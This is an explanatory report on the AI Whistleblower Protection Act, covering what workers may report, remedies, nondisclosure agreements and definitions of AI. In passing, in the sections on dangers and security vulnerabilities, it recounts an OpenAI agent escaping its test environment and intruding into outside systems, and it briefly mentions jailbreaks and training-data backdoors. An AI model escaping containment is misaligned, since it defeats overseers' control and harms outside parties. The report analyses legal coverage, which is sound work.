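# The AI Whistleblower Protection Act of 2025: what it lets people report, who is protected and whom they may tell

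## The bill and the gap in the law it was written to fill

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would forbid employers to punish workers who report certain problems with artificial intelligence to the government or inside their own company. A worker could report an "AI violation", meaning a breach of federal law connected with AI or a failure to respond to a serious danger from it. A worker could also report an "AI security vulnerability", a lapse that might let someone steal or otherwise acquire the most advanced AI technology. As of early December 2026, the bill remains a proposal.

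Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who chairs the Judiciary Committee, introduced the bill as S. 1792 on 15 May 2025. His five co-sponsors were the Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley and the Democrats Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz. The Senate referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. Two California representatives, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Ted Lieu, sponsored the House companion, H.R. 3460. In *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), Coons's office said the bill was a response to AI companies' restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements, which deter current and former staff from going to the federal government.

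The bill drew support early. Senator Grassley's office publicized a letter in which 22 groups, among them the National Whistleblower Center and the Center for Democracy & Technology, urged the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, to back it. Obernolte, who sponsored the House version, had also led the effort in Congress to stop states from regulating AI, so the bill's backers included a skeptic of AI regulation. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, thought the bill as likely to pass as any AI measure they had seen, and noted that industry had hardly pushed back. Fifteen months after its introduction, however, the bill had not reached a vote, and Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, were still looking for its best chance of getting one.

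They saw that chance in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill that Congress treats as must-pass. In June 2026 Grassley and Coons offered nearly identical whistleblower protections as an amendment to the Senate's version for fiscal year 2027. The Congressional Record (2026) for 24 June lists it as SA 6115, one of more than 200 amendments that senators filed that day, and records that it "was ordered to lie on the table". This phrase is routine for a newly filed amendment. It means that the Senate has neither adopted nor rejected the amendment, and a senator can call it up later.

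Senate Democrats then blocked the Senate's version of the defense bill in mid-July over the war in Iran, and on 22 July the House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212, according to *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026). House leaders also arranged to attach a disputed voter-identification bill before sending it on. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House's text with one that only the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved. No Senate vote on SA 6115 is known. Negotiators could still write its language into a final compromise, but this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Every bill it has not enacted lapses then, including S. 1792 and H.R. 3460, and the sponsors would have to introduce the bill again under a new number. According to *The GOP's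 national security lame-duck priorities* (Brest, 2026), Republicans had a couple of weeks in mid-November to pass what they could before losing their majority. A broader bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also has whistleblower provisions, but they are narrower.

### How an anti-retaliation law works

A whistleblower law regulates how a company treats people who report it, not what the company builds or sells. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, by the legal think tank LawAI, describes the standard case, in which an employee notices that the employer is breaking the law, tells the authorities and is fired for it. The law lets the employee seek money or reinstatement by suing or by complaining to a government agency. The public benefits because the next employee who notices something has less to fear from reporting it.

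A claim under the bill would need four elements. The worker must belong to the protected class, which is roughly the company's current and former employees and independent contractors. The report must concern an AI violation or an AI security vulnerability. It must go to someone on the bill's list of recipients, which includes regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress and certain people inside the company, but not journalists. And the employer must have punished the worker because of the report. If any element is missing, the claim fails, however serious the problem was. Punishment includes firing, demotion, suspension, threats, blacklisting, harassment, and discrimination "in any other manner" in the terms of a person's work or in their treatment after leaving. The bill would give the same protection to workers who testify in an official investigation or assist one.

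The bill protects a worker who reports conduct that she "reasonably believes" to be an AI violation or security vulnerability, even if she is wrong. For example, an engineer might find logs suggesting that her company trained a model on hospital records in breach of federal privacy law, and tell the regulator. She might not know that the patients had agreed to this, because she had no access to the documents. The bill would still protect her, because a competent colleague looking at the same logs would have drawn the same conclusion.

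Supporters sometimes describe this standard as "good faith"; the 22 groups' letter, for example, refers to people who come forward in good faith. The bill does not use the phrase, and the two tests can lead to different results. Good faith is about honesty, so an engineer who sincerely misreads a log that any colleague would have understood has acted in good faith, but her belief may not be reasonable. A resentful employee with solid evidence has a poor motive but a reasonable belief, so the bill's wording would cover him. The wording also covers information about an actual violation, without mentioning belief, so a worker whose report proves correct should not have to defend the reasoning behind it.

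### The gap and the OpenAI exit agreements

By default, as LawAI explains, no federal statute protects private-sector workers from retaliation for whistleblowing. Congress has instead legislated industry by industry and subject by subject. The Federal Railroad Safety Act covers railroad employees, the Food Safety Modernization Act covers people who process and transport food, and the Occupational Safety and Health Act covers employees who file workplace safety complaints. None of these covers an AI researcher worried about what a model can do. Judges in many states will also refuse to uphold a firing that violates a clearly established public policy, but even a lawyer finds it hard to predict whether a given disclosure will qualify, so this offers little reassurance to someone deciding whether to risk a job.

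State laws fill part of the gap. The most important is California Labor Code section 1102.5, because most of the companies building the most advanced models have their headquarters in California. It protects public and private employees who report a breach of any federal, state or local law, whether to a government agency or internally. LawAI calls it quite strong, but it covers only reports of lawbreaking. LawAI's example is a safety test in which a model, after a little manipulation, gives very effective help with making a biological weapon. If the company releases the model anyway and no law forbids the release, section 1102.5 does not protect a tester who alerts the government.

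California has since narrowed this gap without closing it. Its 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, protects some reports of danger, but according to Sayidali and colleagues, only when the danger could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments also reduced the number of people who qualify. Protection also depends heavily on where a person works, because a few states go further for workers in general. Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the exception to the pattern of state laws covering only illegal conduct, and LawAI points to Illinois, whose statute extends to substantial and specific dangers.

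The gap became a political issue in May 2024, when news broke that OpenAI was asking departing employees to sign nondisclosure and nondisparagement terms so broad that they barred them from ever criticizing the company, even on the basis of public facts. Those who refused stood to lose their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, refused to sign, which put nearly $2 million at risk, according to Sayidali and colleagues. In response to the press coverage, OpenAI apologized and promised not to enforce the terms.

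In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws were of little use because those laws deal with illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were "not yet regulated". Lawyers for OpenAI employees also wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), arguing that the agreements broke securities rules, and Grassley wrote to the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. The bill addresses both complaints by covering dangers that break no law and including a clause on contracts. Bullock and Arnold argue for legislating even after OpenAI's retreat, because the company's promise bound only itself and the law still allowed any competitor to propose such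 terms.

### Enforcement, nondisclosure agreements and equity

A worker who suffered retaliation would first file a complaint with the Secretary of Labor. If the Secretary reached no final decision within 180 days, and the worker had not caused the delay in bad faith, the worker could sue in federal district court, where either side could request a jury. The Labor Department stage would follow the procedures and burdens of proof in an existing law for airline workers. The worker would have to show only that the report was a "contributing factor" in the punishment, one cause among possibly several. The employer would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. A worker who won would get the job back with full seniority, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal fees. The worker could sue up to six years after the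 retaliation, and in some readings later, but only after filing a complaint with the Labor Department, and the airline law allows just 90 days to file it.

The burden of proof matters because employers seldom admit to retaliation. Sayidali and colleagues cite the firing of a senior OpenAI safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said that her objections had nothing to do with it and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. The bill might not have covered her objections, but if it had, she would have needed to prove only that they contributed to her firing, not that OpenAI's stated reason was false. The bill is weaker on financial penalties. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that it has no fine for retaliation, so a company would owe only what it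 owed the worker. They propose penalties of up to 1% of worldwide revenue for firms with revenue in the billions. They also propose that the law presume retaliation when an employer punishes a worker within 90 days of the report, unless the employer can rebut it.

Under the bill, no contract, company policy or term of employment could take away or change the rights and remedies it gives workers, and this expressly covers agreements to go through arbitration or mediation before seeking relief. An employee who had signed a broad nondisclosure agreement could still report to a regulator. If the company fired her, it could not argue that she had signed away her rights, or force her into a private hearing. Bullock and Arnold conclude that this "clearly resolves the NDA issue". They accept that courts might already refuse to enforce such an agreement against a genuine whistleblower, but an employee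 cannot be sure of that without a plain statement in federal law, and the prospect of a lawsuit is frightening even when the company would lose.

Sayidali and colleagues answer that the clause helps people who have already spoken and now have to defend themselves against the company, but does little for a researcher who is still deciding whether to report and has signed an agreement that appears to forbid it. They cite a March 2026 report from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, which found that sweeping agreements discourage reporting even when no court would enforce them, because employees do not know they are unenforceable. Their model is SEC Rule 21F-17, which a company breaks by imposing an agreement that impedes reports to the SEC, even if the agreement never silences anyone. The SEC brought a record number of such cases in fiscal year 2024, and one ended in an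 $18 million penalty. Gitau and colleagues, a team that includes Sayidali and both coauthors, recommend adding a similar ban to the bill.

Both camps agree that even unenforceable agreements frighten people, but they disagree about whether a statement in a statute is enough to prevent that. The auditor's finding supports the critics: a clause that voids an agreement does not change the text the employee signed. Some workers would hear about a new federal law, as LawAI argues, and perhaps many would in such a small and closely watched industry. The SEC's rule has not solved the problem either, since the critics themselves say companies keep writing such agreements despite it. But the rule does let a regulator act against an agreement before any employee has taken the risk of reporting.

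The waiver clause does not cover trade secrets. The bill protects only a "lawful act" of reporting. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to a person who reveals a trade secret in confidence to the government or a lawyer, but only if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Someone who reveals a trade secret to report a danger that breaks no law may fall outside that immunity, and the employer could then argue that the report was not lawful. The bill does not resolve this question.

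The critics also fault the bill for not mentioning equity. Shares make up a large part of pay at many leading AI companies, and because they are hard to sell, employees often depend on sales that the company organizes. Sayidali and colleagues think a court might read the bill's general ban on discrimination to cover a company that takes back or freezes a whistleblower's equity, or might dismiss the loss as too speculative to value, particularly if the company is private. They want to add one sentence to the bill that names equity clawbacks as retaliation.

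That sentence would be worth having, but it would not have helped Kokotajlo under the bill's wording. OpenAI threatened his shares because he would not sign the agreement, before he had reported anything to anyone on the bill's list, and the bill forbids only punishment for a protected act. He also wanted to be free to warn the public, which the bill does not protect. A ban on the agreement itself, like the SEC's rule, would come closer to covering his case, but only if Congress wrote it to cover more than reports to government.

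## AI violations: breaches of federal law and unanswered dangers

These remedies are available only if the worker's report concerns something the bill covers. Often that will be an "AI violation", which section 2(2) of the U.S. Senate bill defines in two ways. The first is any breach of a federal statute or regulation that is "related to or committed during" the development, deployment or use of AI. The second is "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. Either is enough on its own, so a worker who reports an unanswered danger need not identify a broken law.

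### Breaches of federal law

The part of the definition that covers lawbreaking extends beyond laws about AI. Suppose that a mortgage broker's staff use a chatbot to produce fake pay slips and send them to banks. The broker would be using AI to commit bank fraud, an old federal crime. A clerk who told the FBI would be reporting an AI violation, although her employer builds no AI. *The Great American AI Act discussion draft* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June, proposes special penalties for mail, wire and bank fraud committed with the help of AI. Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, mentions securities law, which an AI company can break in the way it markets its technology or seeks investors for it.

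The breach does not have to be serious, and the words "committed during" widen this part of the definition further. Read literally, they would cover a developer that breaks federal wage law by underpaying the employees who label its training data, because the breach happens during the development of an AI system, even though the wrongdoing has nothing to do with AI. A court might be unwilling to turn an AI statute into a general whistleblower law for every company that uses AI, and might require a closer connection. The House draft avoids the problem by keeping only "related to".

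This part of the definition also covers "any violation", without specifying whose. An employee who tells the authorities that a customer is using the company's model to commit fraud therefore seems to qualify, even if the company itself has done nothing illegal.

Breaches of state law do not count, although states have moved faster than Congress to regulate AI. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A researcher who reports that her employer is ignoring its framework is reporting a breach of California law, so the Act's protection for reporting lawbreaking does not cover her. Gitau and colleagues, writing in July 2026 for the AI Whistleblower Initiative and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, propose covering violations of state laws that relate to AI and letting workers report them to state regulators and attorneys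 general. They point out that the statute protecting federal employees refers to "any law, rule, or regulation" and does not distinguish federal from state law. They accept that covering state violations in a federal statute would add legal complications, but think it perverse for federal law to protect less than some states already do.

The gap is smaller for employees in California, because Labor Code section 1102.5 already covers such reports. The bill would do more for independent contractors and for workers in states with weaker statutes. It would also let Californians seek additional remedies, such as double back pay.

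### What makes a danger substantial and specific

Sayidali and colleagues call the provision on unanswered dangers the bill's defining feature. The provision has several elements, and a report has to satisfy all of them.

The danger must be one that AI "may pose" to public safety, public health or national security, so a worker can report it before anyone is hurt. A hiring model that screens out older applicants does harm but hardly endangers any of the three, so a worker would have to report it as a breach of federal discrimination law instead. The danger must also be "substantial and specific", a phrase taken from 5 U.S.C. 2302(b)(8), which protects whistleblowers in the federal government. That provision covers dangers "to public health or safety", and the bill adds national security.

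The Federal Circuit's *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010) shows how judges apply the phrase. Teresa Chambers, the chief of the U.S. Park Police, told a *Washington Post* reporter in 2003 that her force had too few officers to protect the public, and the Interior Department fired her the following year. The board that hears federal employees' cases held that her remarks were unprotected because they expressed a view on a policy about which reasonable people could disagree. The Federal Circuit rejected that test in 2008 and held that a warning about safety can qualify even if it also criticizes a policy. That would matter in AI companies, where managers can describe almost any decision to release a model as a judgment call.

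The court judges whether a danger is specific by how likely the harm is and how soon it may occur, and whether it is substantial by how bad the consequences would be. In its 2010 decision the court found that one of Chambers's statements clearly passed this test. She had said that accidents were up on the Baltimore-Washington Parkway, which often had two officers on patrol instead of the recommended four. She had identified a cause and a serious consequence that had already happened. Her disclosure that she had asked for $8 million more in funding did not pass, because the figure revealed no danger. Because a protected disclosure does not excuse an employee's other misconduct, the court sent the case back for the board to decide whether the remaining charges justified firing her.

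Harm need not already have occurred. According to the Federal Circuit, successful whistleblowers had shown either past harm or "detailed circumstances giving rise to a likelihood of impending harm". In one of its examples, a body armor designer complained that soldiers would face mines far more powerful than the ones he had been told to design for. In another, an employee of an agency that transports nuclear weapons objected to a plan to put people without the right training in charge of safety, though the court in her case decided only that her allegations were detailed enough for the board to hear. These cases support the view of Sayidali and colleagues that courts have not made employees wait for a catastrophe.

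The body armor case is the closest to a typical AI safety complaint, in which a tester says that a safeguard is too weak for the attacks it will meet. Under the same case law, a "negligible, remote, or ill-defined peril" that involves no particular person, place or thing does not qualify. The armor designer's warning qualified even though he could not say which soldier would step on which mine, because he could describe the threat, the people exposed to it and the reason the protection would fail. The case therefore supports a tester who finds that a model gives useful help with a biological weapon but cannot say who will ask for that help, or where.

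These decisions interpret a different statute, but courts usually assume that when Congress reuses an established phrase, it intends the established meaning. The meaning of "may pose" is less certain because the federal employees' provision does not contain those words. A worker could argue that they lower the probability of harm required for protection, while an employer could reply that they only restate what "danger" already means.

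### The dispute over "appropriately respond"

To be protected, a worker who reports a danger must also report a failure to respond to it appropriately. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete this requirement, which they say has no precedent in federal whistleblower law. They argue that the worker would have to establish both the danger and the inadequacy of the response, while comparable statutes require only the first. The bill does not define an appropriate response, so courts might need years to settle what it means, and the earliest whistleblowers would not know whether they were protected. An employer could also point to any response, however cosmetic, and argue that the worker therefore had no protection.

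The bill's reasonable-belief standard should also apply to whether a response was inadequate, since that is part of the definition of an AI violation. On this reading, a worker would not have to prove that the response was inadequate, only that someone with her knowledge and training could reasonably have thought so. An employer that had merely added a warning label would then gain little by calling it a response. This is an interpretation of the text that no court has had occasion to adopt.

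Even if courts adopted the requirement, it would cause trouble in two situations. The first is when a worker knows about the danger but not about the company's response. A tester may see alarming results and never learn what the security team did with them. If she reports the results to a regulator, her employer can ask what basis she had for any belief about the response. Her answer will be stronger if she asked the company first and got no reply, but asking also alerts the company to a possible whistleblower.

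The other situation is the discovery of a new danger. The bill protects reports to a supervisor, but an engineer who is the first to notice a problem and tells her manager the same day is not reporting a failure to respond, because nobody has had the chance to respond yet. If the manager punishes her, the company could argue that she reported only a danger, which the definition does not cover by itself. A court might avoid this result by treating the release of an inadequately tested model as itself a failure, but the wording does not guarantee this. Gitau and colleagues do not make this point, but it may be the best reason for their amendment, because companies and regulators both want engineers to raise problems early.

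The requirement has some merit because it keeps the definition focused on misconduct. Finding dangerous capabilities is the purpose of safety testing, and a company that finds one and contains it has done nothing wrong. The requirement also limits how much confidential information a worker can pass on about problems already under control, but this benefit is modest because the bill protects reports only to government and to certain people inside the company. Gitau and colleagues accept that the drafters may have meant no harm by the phrase. Deleting it would bring this part of the definition close to the standard for federal employees, which courts have applied for three decades.

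### A model that can attack infrastructure

Bullock and Arnold describe a hypothetical company that trains a model that outperforms its competitors' models. A routine internal evaluation then shows that, with a little manipulation, the model will plan and carry out cyberattacks that could cause tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure to release the model, the company adds safeguards that its employees think users can easily get around, and publicly misrepresents the test results. An employee gives the real results to a government agency in confidence. Bullock and Arnold think it highly uncertain whether the company has broken any law, and doubt that the employee would have any legal recourse today if the company fired her.

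Under the bill she would have a strong claim. Attacks on infrastructure threaten public safety and probably national security. The danger is specific because the evaluation showed what the model can do and how to make it do it, and it is near because the company is releasing the model. She thinks the response is inadequate because the safeguards are easy to defeat, which she can demonstrate. She might also have a claim under the lawbreaking limb, since the false public statements could violate securities law if they misled investors.

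Her position would be weaker if the evaluation found nothing alarming but she feared that models a few generations later would be able to disable a power grid. Bullock and Arnold expect that the bill would not protect reports of "highly speculative future harms", and the case law on timing supports their view. Her claim would be stronger if she had evidence about a particular system, such as partial results showing that a model still in training already succeeds at most steps of an attack, because the harm would then be months away and depend on fewer guesses.

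Or suppose the company delays the release by two weeks and blocks the exact prompts that the testers used, but leaves the underlying ability in place. If she can show that rewording the prompts defeats the fix, a court should find her belief reasonable. If she only thinks the company should have waited two months, and equally qualified colleagues consider the fix sufficient, the outcome is harder to predict. Under *Chambers*, the employer could not dismiss her concern as a mere policy disagreement, but the case does not settle whether a response was appropriate, because that question does not arise under the federal employees' statute.

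Finally, suppose that a company's published policy promises six weeks of safety testing, and managers cut it to one. Nobody has found a danger, partly because the testing was too short. Breaking such a promise does not in itself violate federal law, so neither part of the definition clearly applies. Luskin proposes extending the definition to cover an employer's failure to follow its own safety and security protocols. She argues that this would have covered many of the concerns that AI employees have taken to the press in recent years, such as those about OpenAI's rushed testing of GPT-4 Omni in 2024. One drawback is that a company with strict written rules would be open to more protected reports than a company with vague ones, and might weaken its rules as a result.

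Another House bill would address that drawback. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, would require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that meets federal minimum standards. It would apply to companies that, over three years, took in more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A company that broke its framework would violate federal law, and the whistleblower bill's provision on lawbreaking would cover a worker who reported it. The FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower section of its own, so Congress would have to pass both bills.

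The bill's coverage of dangers would matter most for warnings given before anything goes wrong. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) recounts that in July 2026 an OpenAI agent under evaluation escaped its test environment and intruded into outside systems, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an employee who had seen the risk in advance and told the government, and conclude that current law leaves it unclear whether she would have been protected. Under the bill, her protection would depend on her evidence. She would probably be protected if she reported a known weakness in a particular test environment that managers had declined to fix, but probably not if she had only a general worry that agents might escape.

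### California's law and the House draft

California's SB 53, which is already in force, and section 113 of the draft Great American AI Act also deal with what AI workers can report.

| | Breaches of law | Dangers |
|---|---|---|
| S. 1792 | Any federal law, if the breach relates to AI or occurs during AI work | Substantial and specific dangers to public safety, public health or national security, if the response is inadequate |
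| California's SB 53 | SB 53 itself | Dangers to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage |
| Great American AI Act draft | Any federal law, if the breach relates to AI | None in the definition, but possibly some through a cross-reference |

In Bullock and Arnold's example, the expected damage runs to tens of millions of dollars, far below SB 53's financial threshold, so the employee would need evidence that an attack could kill or injure more than 50 people. Under the federal bill she would not have to put a number on the harm, but SB 53 does not require her to show anything about the company's response.

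The House draft is harder to interpret. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists the House version of the whistleblower bill among the measures that the draft incorporates, and much of section 113 does repeat it. But the draft defines an AI violation only as a breach of federal law and omits unanswered dangers. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes the protection even more narrowly, as covering reports of "a violation of federal AI law". The draft's text actually covers a breach of any federal law, provided that the breach relates to AI. The mortgage broker's clerk would therefore qualify, although the bank fraud statute is not an AI law.

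The summary also omits a cross-reference that could widen what workers may report. Section 113 of the U.S. House of Representatives draft protects "any other lawful disclosure or protected conduct" under paragraphs (8) and (9) of section 2302(b), and paragraph (8) is the source of the phrase "substantial and specific danger". If the cross-reference gives private workers the same list of reportable subjects as federal employees, they could report dangers to public health or safety without showing an inadequate response, as Gitau and colleagues want. They could also report gross mismanagement and abuse of authority, whether or not AI was involved. A court might doubt that Congress meant to do so much in a passing reference, and decide that a disclosure is "under" paragraph (8) only when a federal employee makes it. The cross-reference would then add almost no protection for workers at AI companies.

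The ambiguity matters more because the draft would also override, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Trahan's office says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that the draft would turn SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois, including their whistleblower protections, into national standards. DLA Piper thinks the draft could preempt all three. If it overrode SB 53's whistleblower protections too, a tester in California would lose an explicit right to report catastrophic dangers and be left with a cross-reference that might not apply to her.

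## AI security vulnerabilities and what counts as AI

The bill's other category of reportable problem is the "AI security vulnerability". Section 2(1) of the U.S. Senate bill defines this as "any failure or lapse in security that could potentially allow" emerging AI technology "to be acquired by a person", including a foreign entity, "by theft or ...". This covers a worker who notices that hundreds of colleagues can copy the company's best model onto a laptop, even if she knows of no broken law or dangerous model.

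### A narrow kind of vulnerability

Security engineers use "vulnerability" for almost any weakness an attacker could exploit. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* summarizes a bill that would set up a voluntary federal program to collect reports of AI "vulnerabilities, failures, and other flaws". The House discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, lists threats such as model tampering, data leakage and jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards).

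Section 2(1) covers only lapses that could let someone acquire the technology. Jailbreaks fall outside the definition because they make a model misbehave without letting anyone acquire it. Corrupting training data to plant a hidden backdoor is also excluded, since it does serious damage but doesn't give the attacker the technology. The definition would also exclude the OpenAI agent's escape from its test environment in July 2026, unless the same flaw would have let a person take the model. A worker who reports one of these problems would instead have to show a breach of federal law or a failure to respond to a danger.

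The bill's sponsors have described it more broadly. In *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, Obernolte said that the bill would help "protect the integrity of our AI systems". In security work, integrity means that nobody has tampered with a system, but the bill's definition of a vulnerability mostly protects the developer's exclusive possession of the system.

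Within that limit, the term is broad. Because a lapse need only "potentially allow" an acquisition, the worker does not have to show that anyone has stolen the technology or tried to. Nor does she have to identify a broken law or a danger to the public, or show that the company responded badly. The bill therefore covers an engineer's report to her manager about an unprotected server she found that day, though it may not cover an equally prompt report of a newly discovered danger. The lapse also need not be the employer's, so a cloud provider's technician could report that a customer's model was exposed.

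An AI security vulnerability must still involve a lapse in security. Publishing a model for anyone to download is not a lapse, and neither is knowingly selling it to a foreign buyer. If the sale broke export law, however, a worker could report it as an AI violation.

### State of the art at the time of the lapse

To count as an AI security vulnerability, a lapse must expose "emerging artificial intelligence technology". The bill defines this as any artificial system whose performance, complexity or autonomy matches or exceeds what people generally consider state of the art "as of the time of the AI security vulnerability". The definition therefore covers models comparable to the best, not only the single leading model.

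A security lapse that qualifies when a model is new may not qualify when the model is older. Suppose a faulty storage setting exposes a company's flagship model in January. An engineer who reports this in December would still qualify, even if better models had appeared since, because the model is compared with the state of the art in January. If the setting first exposed the same model in December, the report might not qualify. If the setting stayed faulty all year, she could rely on the months when the model was new.

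The limit makes some sense as a way to protect American companies' lead, since a foreign rival has the most to gain from stealing the newest technology. It makes less sense as a way to protect the public, because a model that can plan an attack on a power grid can still do so after a competitor releases a better one.

The bill also has no official list or technical threshold for what counts as state of the art, and it gives nobody the job of setting one. The House draft, by contrast, defines a frontier model partly by whether its training used more than 10^26 operations, which someone inside the company can check. That threshold would become outdated, since ordinary models may eventually pass it and an efficient model might match the best without reaching it. The draft therefore tells the director of a federal AI center to recommend updates. Under the whistleblower bill, the Labor Department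 or a jury would decide after the event whether a system was state of the art, probably with the help of expert witnesses.

The reasonable-belief standard would reduce this uncertainty, because the worker would only need to reasonably believe that the model was comparable to the best. Such a belief is easy to justify if the model topped the public rankings when the lapse occurred. It is harder to justify if the model ranked tenth, or if it was unreleased and nobody outside the company had tested it.

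It is also unclear which systems should be compared. The definition is not limited to general-purpose models, so a small firm's program that reads medical scans better than any rival might qualify. The definition also refers to "complexity", which is not a capability, so read literally it might cover an enormous model that performs poorly.

Summaries of the bill can hide these problems. In June 2025, Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises employers, described AI security vulnerabilities as flaws that could enable the theft or unauthorized acquisition of "AI systems", without mentioning the state of the art. A worker who relied on that description might report a lapse involving an old model and later learn that this part of the bill did not protect her.

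### From exposed weights to outdated models

The clearest case of an AI security vulnerability is a lapse that exposes a leading model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's permission or safeguards. A court would be unlikely to accept an employer's argument that a file of numbers is not a "system", because the weights are what a thief would need most, and excluding them would leave out the theft the bill is most obviously meant to prevent.

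It is less clear whether the bill covers security lapses that expose training methods. Bullock and Arnold read it as covering lapses that could let bad actors steal "model weights or algorithmic secrets". But emerging technology has to be an "artificial system", and a memo explaining how to train a model more cheaply is not a system. A worker has a better case if the lapse exposes the training software itself, because the definition of "artificial system" includes software made mainly for developing AI. She would still have to argue that this software, and not just the model it produces, performs at the level of the state of the art. Bullock and Arnold's reading fits the provision's purpose, but the wording does not guarantee that result. Once somebody has taken the memo, she could report the theft as an AI violation, because stealing trade secrets is already a federal crime, but the bill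 may not cover a warning given before the theft, when it would be most useful.

A rival can also copy a model's abilities without breaking in, by sending it a very large number of questions through the public interface and training its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. An employee who reports that her company does nothing to detect distillation could plausibly argue that the missing controls are a lapse in security and that "other means" covers this way of acquiring the technology. The company could plausibly answer that the interface worked as intended and that the rival acquired only answers, from which it built a different and perhaps weaker system.

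Other senators have written language that would avoid the dispute by explicitly covering training secrets and distillation. The Congressional Record (2026) for 13 July contains an amendment to the defense bill by Adam Schiff and Jim Banks, which would let companies cooperate on AI security risks without breaking antitrust law. Its definition of "unauthorized access" includes tampering, copying weights "or other nonpublic model information", and systematic querying "designed to distill, replicate, or reconstruct model capabilities". The Senate has not adopted the amendment, and it concerns a different subject, so it is weak evidence of what the whistleblower bill means.

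A flaw that lets one chatbot user read another's conversations is almost certainly not an AI security vulnerability, because that user acquires data and not the model. The exception would be a leak that included passwords to the servers holding the model's weights. A worker who reports the flaw might still be reporting an AI violation. For example, federal privacy rules protect many health records, and a company that promised its users confidentiality may have broken the federal ban on deceptive business practices.

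Suppose a company leaves the weights of a long-superseded model on an open server. This does not by itself qualify as an AI security vulnerability, but an engineer should check whether the same weakness affects the current model. If it does, her report concerns a lapse that could expose state-of-the-art technology. Otherwise, she could still report the company for not responding to a danger, provided that the old model can do serious harm and the company has failed to secure it.

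Gitau and colleagues propose amendments to many parts of the bill but not to this definition. A short addition naming weights, training code and confidential training methods would resolve the most important of these doubts.

### A definition assembled from two defense laws

Both categories of reportable problem depend on what counts as AI. The bill's definition of "artificial intelligence" has five parts, and a technology needs to fit only one.

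| Part | What it covers | Uses the term "artificial system"? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Systems that perform tasks in unpredictable circumstances without much human oversight, or that learn from experience and data | Yes |
| B | Systems that solve tasks requiring human-like abilities, such as perception, planning or physical action | Yes |
| C | Systems meant to think or act like a human, including neural networks | Yes |
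| D | Sets of techniques, including machine learning, meant to approximate a cognitive task | No |
| E | Systems meant to act rationally, including software agents and robots | Yes |

This list comes almost word for word from section 238(g) of the fiscal 2019 defense act, the John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019), the same section required the Secretary of Defense to produce a definition of AI by August 2019, but the government still had no official one by that November. Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time* (2026) identifies this provisional list as the definition that other laws and bills most often adopt unchanged by reference.

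The drafters could have used the newer definition in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* notes that this act defines AI as a "machine-based system" that pursues objectives set by humans. The older five-part list is less tidy, but its breadth suits a whistleblower law, because a worker should not lose protection over a technical argument about what AI is. The word "includes" before the list makes the definition broader still, since a court could recognize forms of AI that none of the five parts describes. Fisher Phillips concluded that the bill would apply to "just about any AI system".

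The definition of "artificial system" has a different origin. It covers any data system, software, application, tool or utility that runs at least partly on machine learning "or other forms of artificial intelligence". The Advancing American AI Act, a 2022 law on the federal government's use of AI, defines "AI system" in nearly the same words. The bill keeps a reference to an "agency business process", which makes little sense for a private employer. The House draft deletes the word "agency".

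Grassley's office says that the bill "merges existing AI and whistleblower protection laws", but combining their definitions of AI made them circular. The 2019 act uses "artificial system" without defining it, so the words have their ordinary meaning. The 2022 law defines "AI system" as a product that uses AI. The whistleblower bill applies the 2022 definition to the 2019 term. As a result, four of the five parts of its definition of artificial intelligence refer to an artificial system, which the bill defines as a system that uses machine learning or another form of artificial intelligence. A bill that Ted Lieu's office published in April 2026 uses the same wording but keeps the term "artificial intelligence system", which suggests that changing the term caused the problem.

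The circular definition causes no problem in the most important cases. A large language model uses machine learning, so it is an artificial system whatever else "artificial intelligence" means. The circularity does cause difficulty for software that does not learn, such as a scheduling program that follows rules written by hand. Part D avoids this difficulty because it covers techniques without mentioning an artificial system. If the program's rules are techniques for approximating a cognitive task such as planning, they are a form of AI, and the program that uses them is an artificial system.

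### Word processors, maps and chatbots

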